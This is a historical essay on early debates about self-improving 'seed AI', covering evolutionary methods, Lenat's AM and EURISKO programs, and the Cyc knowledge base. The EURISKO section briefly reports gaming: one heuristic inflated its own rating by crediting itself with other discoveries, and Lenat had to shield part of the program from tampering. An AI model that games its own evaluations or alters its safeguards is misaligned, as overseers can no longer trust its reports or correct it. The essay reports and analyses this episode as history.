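An evolutionary algorithm can find a design that works without anyone understanding why it works, so it might get past the limits of human designers. But it needs a fitness function that rewards partial progress. For example, finding one particular string of 100 ones and zeros by random guessing would take around 10³⁰ attempts. If the score is the number of correct digits, even a very simple evolutionary algorithm usually finds the string within a couple of thousand attempts. If a string scores nothing until every digit is right, the algorithm does no better than guessing.

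Most random changes to ordinary computer code make the program crash. In a reply to the announcement of "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a" in May 2000, Leitl suggested first evolving the method of mutation itself. The computer would start with a population of small programs that alter other programs, let them work on one another, and discard those that crashed or ran for too long. Eventually it might find a "magic mutation function" whose changes usually left a working program. He believed that biological evolution had done something similar. A mutation can move an animal's limb to another part of its body without turning the limb into a random mass of tissue, because the genome has evolved a modular way of describing bodies.

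Leitl argued in May 2001 that researchers had not given evolution a fair trial. He wrote that they used tiny populations and too few generations because their hardware was poor and scoring each candidate took a long time. They also fixed the mutation method in advance, he said, and then complained that the approach worked only on small problems. He admitted that his account of what they were missing was "pure speculation".

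In October 2000, Leitl sketched a machine for evolving networks that connected an artificial creature's senses to its movements. The wiring, how it grew and the mutation method would all be open to change. The machine would have about a thousand signal-processing chips in a large computer case, draw 2 to 5 kilowatts, and have roughly a gigabyte of memory in total, enough to simulate about a billion simple cells. Leitl thought an AI would need far more powerful hardware, and wrote that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" until Yudkowsky had that hardware and used it to breed an AI.

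Leitl's best evidence was that evolution had already produced human intelligence, while nobody had done so by programming. But evolution had needed a planet and, by his estimate, about a billion years. He thought the builders of an AI would have to repeat at least part of that computation, and in 2002 he did not expect human-level AI for decades. He gave 2040 as the earliest date for the necessary molecular hardware, but called the date meaningless. Evolution in computers had also not yet produced the "adaptive, robust, complex systems" that Leitl said only evolution could deliver. It had produced small circuits in the laboratory, and Sullivan noted that a celebrated one worked only within a narrow range of temperatures.

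Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Stockholm, had tried to evolve mutation methods and found it very hard. He wrote in May 2001 that evolutionary algorithms were great for specialised modules but lousy at complex or ill-defined problems. A good mutation method depends on the problem, and he thought none existed for arbitrary complex problems. More computing power would help, but he had seen no evidence that it would produce smarter behaviour without better algorithms. Leitl agreed that no amount of computing would rescue a run that began with the wrong parameters, so his case against building AI by hand was stronger than his case for evolving it.

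### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* (September 2000), Leitl asked Yudkowsky how a team of human programmers would get past the complexity barrier and build the seed AI without evolutionary algorithms. He wanted evidence that it could be done, or at least a theoretical argument.

In a reply that Atkins quoted the next day, Yudkowsky called evolution "the degenerate case of intelligent design in which intelligence equals zero". He asked why a seed AI, if he had one, should test millions of unintelligent mutations when it could test millions of intelligent ones.

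This is a good argument about what a seed AI should do once it exists, because a program that understands code can concentrate on changes that are likely to help. In January 2001 Yudkowsky told Sandberg that intelligence is useful because the real world has regularities to exploit, and Sandberg accepted the point. But Leitl had asked how people would build the first seed AI, and the reply started from the assumption that they had one. Matt Gingell, another list member, quickly noticed this and wrote that evolution is interesting as a way to start precisely because it does not require an intelligent machine to exist already.

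Yudkowsky replied that intelligence comes in degrees and that a builder should use even a little of it. He argued that a program with no real understanding could still do better than blind mutation by changing meaningful features instead of raw data. In a drawing program, for example, it could change the radius of a circle instead of flipping individual pixels. He thought this required no more intelligence than the AI's sensory systems would have.

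This was a better answer, because it gave the seed AI a gradual way to begin. It also brought Yudkowsky closer to Leitl than either acknowledged. Both wanted a way to generate changes that usually left the design working. Leitl wanted the computer to evolve it, while Yudkowsky wanted people to write it as part of the domdules that were to let the AI represent each subject. Writing domdules for code, vision and everything else the AI needed was exactly the work that Leitl thought a human team could not do.

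In late 1998 Yudkowsky gave a similar answer to Leitl's claim that designed systems are fragile. He said that human designs are fragile because people are slow and can attend to only one thing at a time, and that seed AIs would not have this problem. However, people would design the first version, so it would have the weaknesses of a human design.

Yudkowsky (2001) came closest to describing how such an AI would be built in *Milestones for GISAI*, published in August 2001. At the first milestone, the parts would work in isolation, and at the second, they would all work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. Nothing about this thought would be spontaneous, because the builders would have worked out exactly how it should go and prepared all the machinery in advance. This is a sensible order of work, and programmers could check whether they had reached each milestone. But it requires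 a group of people to understand in detail how every part of a mind contributes to a thought, and Yudkowsky gave no evidence that they could.

Atkins did not dismiss the proposal as empty talk, but she doubted that Yudkowsky and "a company of master-hackers" could program an AI's senses from scratch. She expected fast evolutionary algorithms to be essential for tuning the senses and many other subsystems. People would design the overall structure, and automatic search would fill in details too messy to write by hand. In October 2000 Brian Atkins, the director of the Singularity Institute, told Leitl that the institute had no plans at that point to use evolutionary programming. He said this to reassure Leitl, who feared what evolved AI might do.

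### Burkhead's challenge

Leitl argued that people could not write a mind, while Lyle Burkhead, a former member of the Extropians list, asked how big a job it would be. On his website, Geniebusters, Burkhead mainly attacked Eric Drexler's claim in *Engines of Creation* that nanotechnology would lead suddenly to machines able to make anything on request. His method was "calibration", comparing an imagined technology with a real one. In a passage on AI that Yudkowsky quoted in April 1999, Burkhead asked whether writing a program that could serve as a coder would be more or less complex than writing Windows 2000, the operating system Microsoft was then developing, and whether anyone was working on such a program.

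Sandberg brought the site into the debate that March, during a thread about Yudkowsky's AI. He wrote that too many discussions of superintelligence lacked calibration, by which he meant checking ideas against reality. He argued that technology does not necessarily advance in jumps, that economics always matters, and that if one group knows something, others are probably close behind. According to a message that Burkhead quoted, Yudkowsky's most realistic date for a seed AI at that time was 2020 and his most optimistic was 2006. Burkhead told the list that its members were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists.

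Yudkowsky said he had time to look at only two chapters, and referred Burkhead to "Coding a Transhuman AI". He argued that an AI would be native to code, as people are not, and would do most of its programming by reflex, so even a "coder drone" that could not design a system would outprogram the whole human race. He thought Burkhead should be asking about coding that was incredibly fast but stupid, or coding entirely beyond human ability. Burkhead had asked how much work it would take to write the program, but Yudkowsky's answer, like his reply to Leitl, described what the program would do once somebody had written it.

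A slide in *Delivered source lines per person*, from a University of Washington course taught in early 2001, gives a common figure of about 1,000 finished lines of code per programmer per year, including documentation. At that rate, ten people starting in 2000 would have written roughly 100,000 lines by Yudkowsky's target date of 2010. If they were ten times as productive, they would have written a million. Nobody had specified a seed AI in enough detail to tell whether either number would be enough.

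Burkhead also argued more generally that intelligent machines would not work for free, because either people program a robot, which takes labour, or the robot makes its own decisions and expects to be paid. The replies were strong. Sunley pointed out that his new computer had cost about $900, while his father's far simpler one had cost about $2,000 a decade earlier, so a more complex machine need not cost more. Once someone has written a program, anyone can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Peter McCluskey recalled that free search engines had seemed implausible to him ten years before. Copying makes an AI cheaper to use, but it does not reduce the cost of writing the first one.

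Other critics faulted the whole site. Mark Gubrud reviewed it for the Foresight Institute in *Drexler Debunked?* and found some interesting points but no calculations. He also described Burkhead as apparently a Holocaust denier and a racist, though that does not affect whether the comparison with Windows was fair. Yudkowsky called the site a straw man and said that critics of AI should address his design document, not *Engines of Creation*. Burkhead replied that this was ungracious from someone who had only glanced at the site.

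In April 1999 Burkhead also urged Yudkowsky to treat the AI as a business and divide it into steps that would each make a profit, as the makers of the design program AutoCAD had done. Yudkowsky's short-lived plan for an AI industry, which he made public nine months later, somewhat resembled this approach.

### Ordinary programs and a program that writes itself

Billy Brown gave the best rule for using such comparisons, telling Burkhead in *Geniebusters* that they mean something only when the two systems have similar properties (Brown, 1999). Like Windows, the first version of a seed AI would be a large program written by people, with many parts that had to work together. It would be harder to write in one respect, because Microsoft's programmers knew what an operating system was supposed to do and could test whether it did it, while nobody had a specification for a mind. Its great advantage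 would be that, unlike Windows, it could help write its own next version.

The value of that help was uncertain even for simple changes. Atkins noted in 2002 that experts had only rules of thumb for improving software, so there was little established knowledge to give a self-improving program. Yet she believed that most software could be made ten times better without much specialised knowledge. People left it alone because they feared breaking something, or would have to prove that they had not. A program that rewrote itself would have the same problem, and a mistake could damage the part that looked for mistakes.

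Goertzel was planning for this in Novamente, Webmind's successor. In the same discussion he said that Novamente would at first rewrite only the procedures that controlled its thinking, which would be written in a special high-level language, and leave its C++ code alone. The first version of these procedures would run about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++, and he hoped to reduce that to ten times. He accepted the loss of speed to keep the complexity manageable. Leitl thought it was wrong to give up speed because he believed starting an AI would take more computing power, but he called the plan "a genuinely interesting experiment" and asked to hear how it went.

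Skill at small programming tasks also does not guarantee skill at large ones. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a recent essay by a programmer who helped to create Google Docs, compares a project that took one person-year with one that took about a hundred person-years. The author argues that forecasters underestimate the work of managing a large project when they expect AI to move easily from short tasks to projects of any size. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's coder drone, which was to write code at enormous speed but could not act as an architect. Yudkowsky himself had named architecture as the worst bottleneck.

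All this experience comes from programs whose abilities people write line by line, so it applies much less to programs that acquire their abilities by learning. Brooks's law is the rule that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Fortune's *Why AI Repeals Brooks’s Law* (2026), an investor's commentary, argues that the problem of coordinating programmers largely disappears in modern AI, which depends more on computing power than on complex engineering. Leitl was right to look for the complexity in the stored pattern rather than in the code, but evolution was not the only way to produce such a pattern.

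## EURISKO as a precedent for self-improving programs

Supporters of seed AI had one example of a program that had rewritten some of its own rules, EURISKO. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 and spent the next six years developing it. He wanted it to discover new heuristics in many fields, including heuristics for discovering heuristics.

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program Lenat had written for his doctoral thesis. AM began with concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, which it used to propose new concepts and look for patterns among examples. It arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, the old claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing useful ideas. Lenat thought this was because AM could not write heuristics for the new fields it reached, so he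 decided that the program should study heuristics too. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) admitted that this had been much harder than he first expected.

### How EURISKO changed its heuristics

EURISKO kept its knowledge in "units", records with named slots that each held a short entry or a small piece of code. In a war game, for example, the unit for an energy gun had slots for the kind of weapon it was, the rules for attacking with it, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. Heuristics were units too, with slots for when they applied, what they did and how much they were worth, so a heuristic that could alter concepts could also alter other heuristics.

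The program chose a topic, picked the most promising task from a ranked list, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded the results. Lenat described what happened to one heuristic, H12:

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended trying to generalise any operation with such a record, so EURISKO added that task to its list.
2. A further heuristic noticed that H12's quick test of relevance joined several conditions with AND. It made a copy with OR instead, so that meeting any one condition was enough.
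3. The copy claimed to be relevant much more often, but a fuller test showed that it was not. It saved no time either.
4. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another said never to change the main connective in any slot. EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed, and kept the first permanently after tracking how well they all did.

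EURISKO became slightly better at editing its own rules, which is a small example of what a seed AI would have to do. But it had learned only to avoid one kind of bad edit.

Letting heuristics rate one another also caused trouble. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could have tampered with any safeguard in the ordinary code in the same way, so he prevented them from modifying a small part of the program.

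EURISKO did even worse when it worked on its own code. Lenat had stored the procedures that controlled the program as units so that it could improve them, but he reported that its changes always caused bugs. By 1982 he had also described about half of EURISKO's other functions in units. The program sometimes sped itself up by substituting a faster test of whether two things were equal, but most such substitutions were errors. EURISKO had failed at a smaller task than the one Yudkowsky set for his seed AI, which was supposed to redesign its whole architecture.

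### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in the game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices with around ten options each, so there are roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships, far too many for a computer to try all of them.

Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles between different versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided its next changes. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

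Lenat entered the fleet in the national tournament in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981, and won all six rounds. Most of the other players had brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO's side lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the opponent lost about five. After five exchanges the opponent had none left. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Lenat won again with a fleet made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships.

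EURISKO won by finding loopholes. Under the rules, for instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that such discoveries had little to do with real naval warfare. They still showed that the program could find good designs that experienced players had missed. However, the game had complete rules and a quick way to score every design, and no one had either of these for designing a mind.

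Lenat also took part in the search. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of processor time, mostly overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. His impression was that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, and he wrote that neither could have won alone. A run without the morning edits would have been better evidence of what EURISKO could do by itself.

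### Circuits, evolution and mathematics

Lenat next applied EURISKO to computer chips with components stacked in three dimensions. The program would invent a device, work out how it would behave, and check whether that behaviour was useful. At first it combined materials and electric fields, and it quickly reinvented several standard components, including a common type of transistor. Lenat attributed this to their short descriptions in the language he had given the program. James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer advising the project, thought this approach was too fine-grained, so they had EURISKO work with paths for electric current instead.

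EURISKO then found a simple device that performed two logical operations at once, which became the basic building block of its chip designs. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets. The result was more practical than winning a game, though people had again chosen the terms in which the program searched.

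Lenat ran another experiment that is relevant to Leitl's dispute with Yudkowsky about evolution. He simulated competing animals and found that they hardly improved when mutations were random, but improved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. One heuristic made traits more likely to change together if they had done so in earlier successful animals. The result supports Yudkowsky's view that a little intelligence is better than none, although Lenat gave no figures in the paper.

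Lenat did give figures for mathematics. In about 500 hours, EURISKO examined a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, or about one every 45 hours. None of the 11 was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. These totals also don't show whether early discoveries made later ones come faster, which was the question that mattered most for seed AI.

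### Why the discoveries ran out

AM represented each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. To generalise "set of sets", for example, it could replace the word "set" in the code with "list". Lisp is so close to mathematics that small edits like this often produced another meaningful concept. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) concluded that what a program can discover depends crucially on how it represents its concepts.

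As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its edits stopped producing much of value. Heuristics were even harder to edit usefully, because the code for their conditions or actions could run to more than a page. Lenat divided this code among many specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to three, and edits began to work again. But a new field might need new slots, and EURISKO could define some itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found. In the conference version of their paper, Lenat and Brown wrote that finding a suitable representation was as serious a problem as getting knowledge into the machine.

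When Yudkowsky said that EURISKO could not program new domains for itself, he meant that people supplied most of the vocabulary for each new field and EURISKO searched within it. For the war game, for example, Lenat supplied 146 units.

Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both programs, found a more specific reason for AM's failure. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he examined how AM got from sets to numbers. AM replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, which made all lists of five items identical, and Lenat named the resulting objects "Numbers". AM used this method only once. The method recognised only a few simple changes to lists, and the objects it produced had no internal structure that it could work on.

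Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University doubted that anyone knew why AM had worked. In *Lenat's AM program* (1987), he pointed out that Lenat had given three explanations in turn. Lenat first credited the heuristics, then the match between Lisp and mathematics. By 1987, writing with Edward Feigenbaum, he blamed the limits of AM and EURISKO on their lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality", meaning common-sense knowledge. Nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations.

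Dietterich suspected that AM's basic operations produced so many interesting concepts that it hardly needed heuristics to find them. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had rediscovered multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations in every possible way. If Dietterich was right, better heuristics would have helped AM very little, and its success was weak evidence that a program would benefit from improving its own heuristics. But Shen's result concerned only elementary mathematics, so it did not show that brute force could have designed EURISKO's fleets.

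### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In "The Plan to Singularity", Yudkowsky called EURISKO "the best existing example of a seed AI", and of any AI. He thought an AI showed promise if it did at least one thing that no human had done, and EURISKO had passed that test in games and circuit design. He expected his own design to match or exceed EURISKO, and wrote that matching it should be enough for the first stages of his plan.

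Hanson had used EURISKO against him in their 1998 argument over big and small insights. Hanson wrote that Lenat himself had concluded from the program that researchers had already found most of the big insights and now had to collect a great many small pieces of knowledge, which Lenat was doing in Cyc.

"Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky answered the same day. He argued that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight, that heuristics that work on any subject can also improve heuristics, and had then failed with many small ones in Cyc. But even if Cyc had failed, that would not show that more big insights remained to be found. Hanson's appeal to Lenat was not conclusive either. Lenat knew the program better than anyone, but he had changed his explanation twice without a proper test.

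In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that the main gap in his own design was "symbol formation", roughly the ability to form new concepts. EURISKO had struggled with this and with architecture. It was therefore a good example of the problems a seed AI would face, but it gave little reason to think Yudkowsky could solve them.

### The missing source code

Around 2000, outsiders could confirm that EURISKO's fleets had won. A Traveller magazine had published the 1981 results and the winning fleet's full design, and *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) had described the tournament for general readers. But Lenat had not released the code, so outsiders could not check how much of the work the program had done. Yudkowsky thought that if Lenat had released it, a thousand programmers would be experimenting with it.

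The published descriptions of AM and EURISKO did not fully explain how the programs worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure". *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later online post, said that Lenat and Brown's paper did not even make clear what EURISKO's main loop looked like.

The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. A programmer using the name White_Flame noticed file names in Lenat's thesis, searched for them, and found AM, EURISKO and files for the Traveller game in a public archive of old Stanford computer files. Lenat's files had been password-protected while he was alive. White_Flame later added in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that another user had got EURISKO running "with almost no changes".

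Programmers can now read and run EURISKO's code, which supporters of seed AI had known only from Lenat's papers. But White_Flame did not report that anyone had reproduced the program's results in fleet or circuit design. Lenat had designed the fleets on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not be the version he used to design the winning fleets.

A working copy of EURISKO makes better tests possible. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) recommends removing parts of a discovery program to see which ones its results depend on, because an observer's impression that something new has emerged is not enough evidence. Someone could compare EURISKO's runs with and without the ability to change heuristics, and with and without a person editing the results each morning.

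Researchers now publish some of the records that Lenat's paper lacked. *Organon* (2026) reports when an AI agent revised its own search method and how its best score changed during each run. In seven runs, the agent made no progress until after its first revision. This does not prove the revisions caused the gains, because the agent had also had more attempts by then, but the argument over EURISKO lacked this kind of timing information.

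## The Cyc project as evidence about building intelligence by hand

Lenat came to blame the failures of AM and EURISKO on their lack of everyday knowledge, and in 1984 he left Stanford to supply that knowledge by hand. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". It began in Austin, Texas, at a research consortium of American technology companies, and became a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. No other group had tried to write down so much of what people know, so both sides in the argument about seed AI used Cyc as evidence.

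### How people entered common sense

The best-known AI programs of the early 1980s were expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists to a narrow problem such as diagnosing an infection. They were brittle, meaning that they failed outside that problem. Hiltzik (2001) wrote in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a Los Angeles Times article about Cyc, that a program for diagnosing human diseases might conclude that a rusting car had measles. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that a large store of common sense would make such programs less brittle and make it easier to add more knowledge.

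They illustrated this with a medical rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. The rule fails if the patient lies, misunderstands or forgets, and the programmers of an ordinary expert system would have to think of each exception themselves. In Cyc, the programmers would instead connect the interview to general knowledge about communicating and remembering. For example, people communicate successfully only if they understand each other and intend to tell the truth, and they answer correctly only if they remember correctly. The program could then negate each of these conditions to list ways the interview could go wrong.

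Most of the knowledge was far more basic than this. One example that Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave is that you have to be awake to eat. In ordinary logical notation, the rule might look like this:

For every person x and time t: Eating(x, t) → Awake(x, t)

The arrow means that if the left side is true, so is the right side. Suppose someone enters the fact Eating(Fred, noon). The program can substitute Fred for x and noon for t and infer Awake(Fred, noon), which nobody entered. It can also infer from the rule that if Fred was asleep at noon, he was not eating.

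Rules like this have exceptions, so Cyc's builders came to treat most of them as true by default and to file each one under the contexts where it applied. The same knowledge base could then hold both "vampires do not exist", in the context of the real world, and "Dracula is a vampire", in the context of fiction.

The Cyc team first gathered common-sense knowledge by working through a one-volume encyclopedia. The first article was about coke, the fuel, and they entered what it stated, such as that coke is gray and porous and is made by heating coal without air. They then moved each fact to the most general concept for which it held. For instance, nearly everything they had written about irrigation was true of transporting things in general, so they could reuse it for rain.

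Next they wrote down what the author had taken for granted. An encyclopedia doesn't need to explain, for example, that nobody would turn coal into coke unless the coke was worth more than the coal. They also looked for what readers supply between sentences, as in "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To explain why the news would have reached him, the team ended up writing rules about fame, curiosity and people's wish to seem important.

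Once Cyc had an entry for pewter, a worker with little training could copy it and change a few details to make one for a similar alloy. Lenat and colleagues expected this to get easier as the knowledge base grew, because workers would more often find a similar entry to copy. They also expected Cyc to suggest analogies and do some of the editing. Yudkowsky's account of seed AI described a similar feedback loop, in which gains in intelligence, rather than knowledge, would make further gains easier.

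Lenat expected Cyc eventually to learn by reading, but he thought people would first have to enter about a million facts and rules by hand. The program could not get this initial knowledge by reading, because understanding text already requires it. For example, a reader must know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to realise that the pen in "The box is in the pen" is an enclosure and not something to write with.

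### The timetable and the results

The 1985 plan was to encode 400 articles, each of a different kind, and then hire 10 to 50 people to add the remaining 30,000 or so between 1988 and 1993. Most articles were one paragraph long. The team estimated that, at one paragraph per person per day, the second stage would take about 150 person-years, or 30 people working for five years, not counting the original researchers' own work.

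In the plan, Lenat and colleagues also expected that new articles would fairly soon require few new common-sense entries. In 1985 each new article required dozens, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles. At that rate, the last 25,000 articles would need only about 2,500 new entries.

The Cyc researchers were unusually clear about what would count against their project. If they could not get through the 400 sample articles in a few years, they said, they would have to rethink the whole project. If the need for new common-sense entries did not fall, they would have learned something important about common sense and might have to organise it differently.

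In 1986 Lenat estimated that a complete Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules, according to a copy of his Wikipedia biography. By 1995 Cyc had about four times as many, covering roughly 100,000 concepts, and was still incomplete. The table gives Lenat's totals for 1995 and totals published a few years later by Hiltzik and in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). The last row comes from a retrospective by Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). An assertion is a single fact or rule.

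| Year of report | Person-years so far | Money so far | Assertions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 | not given | 1 million | Lenat |
| 2001 | 500 | $50 million | 1.4 million | Hiltzik |
| 2002 | 600 | $60 million | 1.5 million | Stanford Magazine |
| 2025 | 2,000 | $200 million | 30 million | Liu, in Tsai |

If more knowledge makes it easier to add knowledge, the number of assertions added to Cyc per person-year should rise. It was about 10,000 up to 1995, fell to about 1,000 between 1995 and 2001, and averaged about 20,000 after 2002. The work may have eventually become easier, or the later assertions may have been simpler.

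These comparisons are very rough, because the staff did work besides entering knowledge and sometimes removed assertions that had become redundant. Lenat also warned against judging Cyc by its size. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and one general rule that people in one occupation are usually not in another saved the team from writing a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". That is a good reason not to rely on the count, but outsiders had no other published measure of progress.

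Lenat repeatedly postponed the date when Cyc would start learning for itself. In 1990 he expected it to do so by about 1995. In 1995 he wrote that the project was approaching this point and that his hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were "very high". In 2001 his staff were still typing in assertions, and he predicted that volunteers on the Internet would help bring the total to 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knew. Liu's total for 2025 is less than a third of that number.

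Cycorp won government and commercial contracts, and in 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's builders considered the technology ready for use. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still promoted hand-written rules as an alternative to machine learning, which it said could not explain its results. But Liu concluded that Cyc had failed in its main purpose because it never made the promised breakthrough to learning by itself.

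### Problems that more facts did not solve

In 1985 Lenat's team assumed that AI researchers already understood representation and reasoning well enough to build Cyc, and that nobody had yet done the work. The project's history is evidence against that assumption. Cyc's original language described each concept as a record with slots, much as EURISKO had. This worked for "coke is gray" but was awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and for statements about what somebody believes. The team eventually replaced the language with a version of formal logic.

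The Cyc team had also attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team switched to recording that one assertion was more likely than another and having the program compare arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat presented these changes as lessons from building something large, which they were, but they also meant that a good part of the first decade went on problems the plan had treated as solved.

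In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland called Cyc the severest test so far of the idea that a machine can think by manipulating explicit statements. He found Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha's solutions to four old problems disappointing: the nature of substances, causality, reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and the frame problem, which is how a program can work out what an action leaves unchanged without a separate rule for everything.

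An early mistake shows why substances are difficult. Cyc's programmers had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, and the program concluded that a melted bronze statue was still a statue. The programmers could fix this with a rule that statues need to keep their shape, but the same problem comes up with tables, ice cubes and candles. In 1995 Lenat gave a more general version as an example of common sense: half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

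Lenat replied to such criticism that Cyc did not need a single theory of substance, time or causality, which philosophers had failed to find in four thousand years. His team instead wrote many small theories that together covered the common cases. This is a reasonable way to build a useful program, since people also manage without a complete theory of matter. But an intelligent program will also meet uncommon cases, and somebody or something has to notice when none of the small theories fits. If programmers have to do that every time, the program is still brittle, though in fewer cases.

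Other critics thought Lenat was working on the wrong part of the problem. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist whose group produced Copycat, told Hiltzik that he thought intelligence was about making decisions with imperfect knowledge, and that he did not believe it was based on having vast numbers of facts. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, said researchers should concentrate on making programs better at reasoning with facts instead of adding more facts.

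Lenat told Stanford Magazine that such critics suffered from physics envy. He said they were hoping for an equation of thought that would fit on a T-shirt, and that until someone found one, his way was the only way to give a computer common sense. But Pratt could be right without such an equation, because better methods of search and learning might come from years of unglamorous work, as Cyc's facts did.

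### Vaughan Pratt's visit and the Pentagon test

Pratt was one of the few outsiders who had a chance to question Cyc before 2001. In 1994 he spent two and a half hours with the program, supervised by a Cyc engineer. It impressed him by finding inconsistencies between databases, which Lenat had described as one of its main commercial uses. For example, it could flag a personnel record that listed someone as starting work before being born.

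Cyc did much worse on common-sense questions. Pratt asked whether people can run and how big the Earth is, and he recalled to Hiltzik that the program seemed to get stuck searching for the relevant facts. He thought it had no mechanism for finding specific facts, even when it contained them. Cycorp's programmers later told him they had fixed this.

In June 2001, after Leitl pointed the Extropians list to Hiltzik's article, Finney described gaps in Cyc's knowledge, based on Pratt's report of his visit. Cyc recorded that bread is food, but not that it isn't a drink. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. It had the facts that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but nothing connecting hunger with starvation. Pratt had brought a list of questions, but most were so obviously too hard for Cyc that he barely started on the list.

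Pratt's test was one short session with a program that was still growing. By Finney's account, Cyc had about half a million rules at the time. The session was still a fair test of Lenat's central claim, that Cyc would have common sense that other programs did not have. After ten years of work, Cyc lacked facts that any small child knows. Finney doubted that a knowledge base three times as large would do much better. He also thought it a bad sign that, as far as he knew, the company had not invited Pratt or anyone else back to measure the improvement.

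Hanson pointed to better news for Cyc in the same article. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of technical material, then asked them complicated strategic questions. According to the company, Cyc scored higher than all the others combined. Hanson argued that if the organisers had run the test in good faith, the result was strong evidence that Cyc was much better than its competitors.

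Finney saw no conflict between the two results. In the Pentagon test, each team entered the necessary material before the program combined it, a process Cyc and its trainers had practised for years. Pratt had asked questions that nobody had prepared the program to answer, which is a closer test of general intelligence. The company's account, even if accurate, compared Cyc only with other programs of the time, so it could not show how far any of them fell short of a person.

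Cycorp planned to release a small part of the knowledge base for free, as OpenCyc, in July 2001, which would have let more people check the system for themselves. It then postponed the release to late summer, according to another message in the same discussion, and in spring 2002 Stanford Magazine reported that it was still expected later that year. Finney, who thought Lenat had somewhat oversold the system, feared that the public version would disappoint people. When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about Cyc, the evidence available to them was mostly Lenat's descriptions and Pratt's report.

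### Hanson's reading and Yudkowsky's

Hanson had concluded from Cyc that intelligence needs a huge amount of detail. On this view, slow progress was to be expected, and the remedy was to keep working. In 2001 he still defended the project, which he thought was probably a long way from having most of common sense but much further along than any rival. He wrote that if it eventually succeeded, other AI researchers should have to explain why they had not helped.

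In 1998, Yudkowsky thought Cyc had failed all its major goals. He accepted that common-sense knowledge might be important but thought it "obviously can't be implemented as a semantic net", a network of concepts joined by labelled links. On this view, adding more facts would not help because Cyc stored them in the wrong form.

His description of Cyc's notation was out of date. Lenat had explained three years earlier that his team had moved to a more expressive logical language. But the complaint does not depend on the exact notation. Cyc's symbol for "bread" was connected only to other symbols, and the program could not picture a loaf or imagine eating one. Yudkowsky meant his domdules to give an AI something closer to that ability.

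Cyc's failure to connect hunger with starvation fits either view. Hanson could say that Cyc needed one more fact, and that a few million more would fill most such gaps, while Yudkowsky could reply that a program that properly understood hunger would not need to be told. Almost any disappointing result could be explained in both ways, so the two men could draw opposite conclusions from the same project.

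Cycorp could have produced better evidence by giving Pratt's questions to the program every year and publishing the scores. Steady improvement as the knowledge base grew would have supported Hanson's view, and a plateau would have supported Yudkowsky's. Testing the representation directly would have required putting the same knowledge into two different forms and comparing the results. Nobody had done this, and it would have been very expensive on Cyc's scale.

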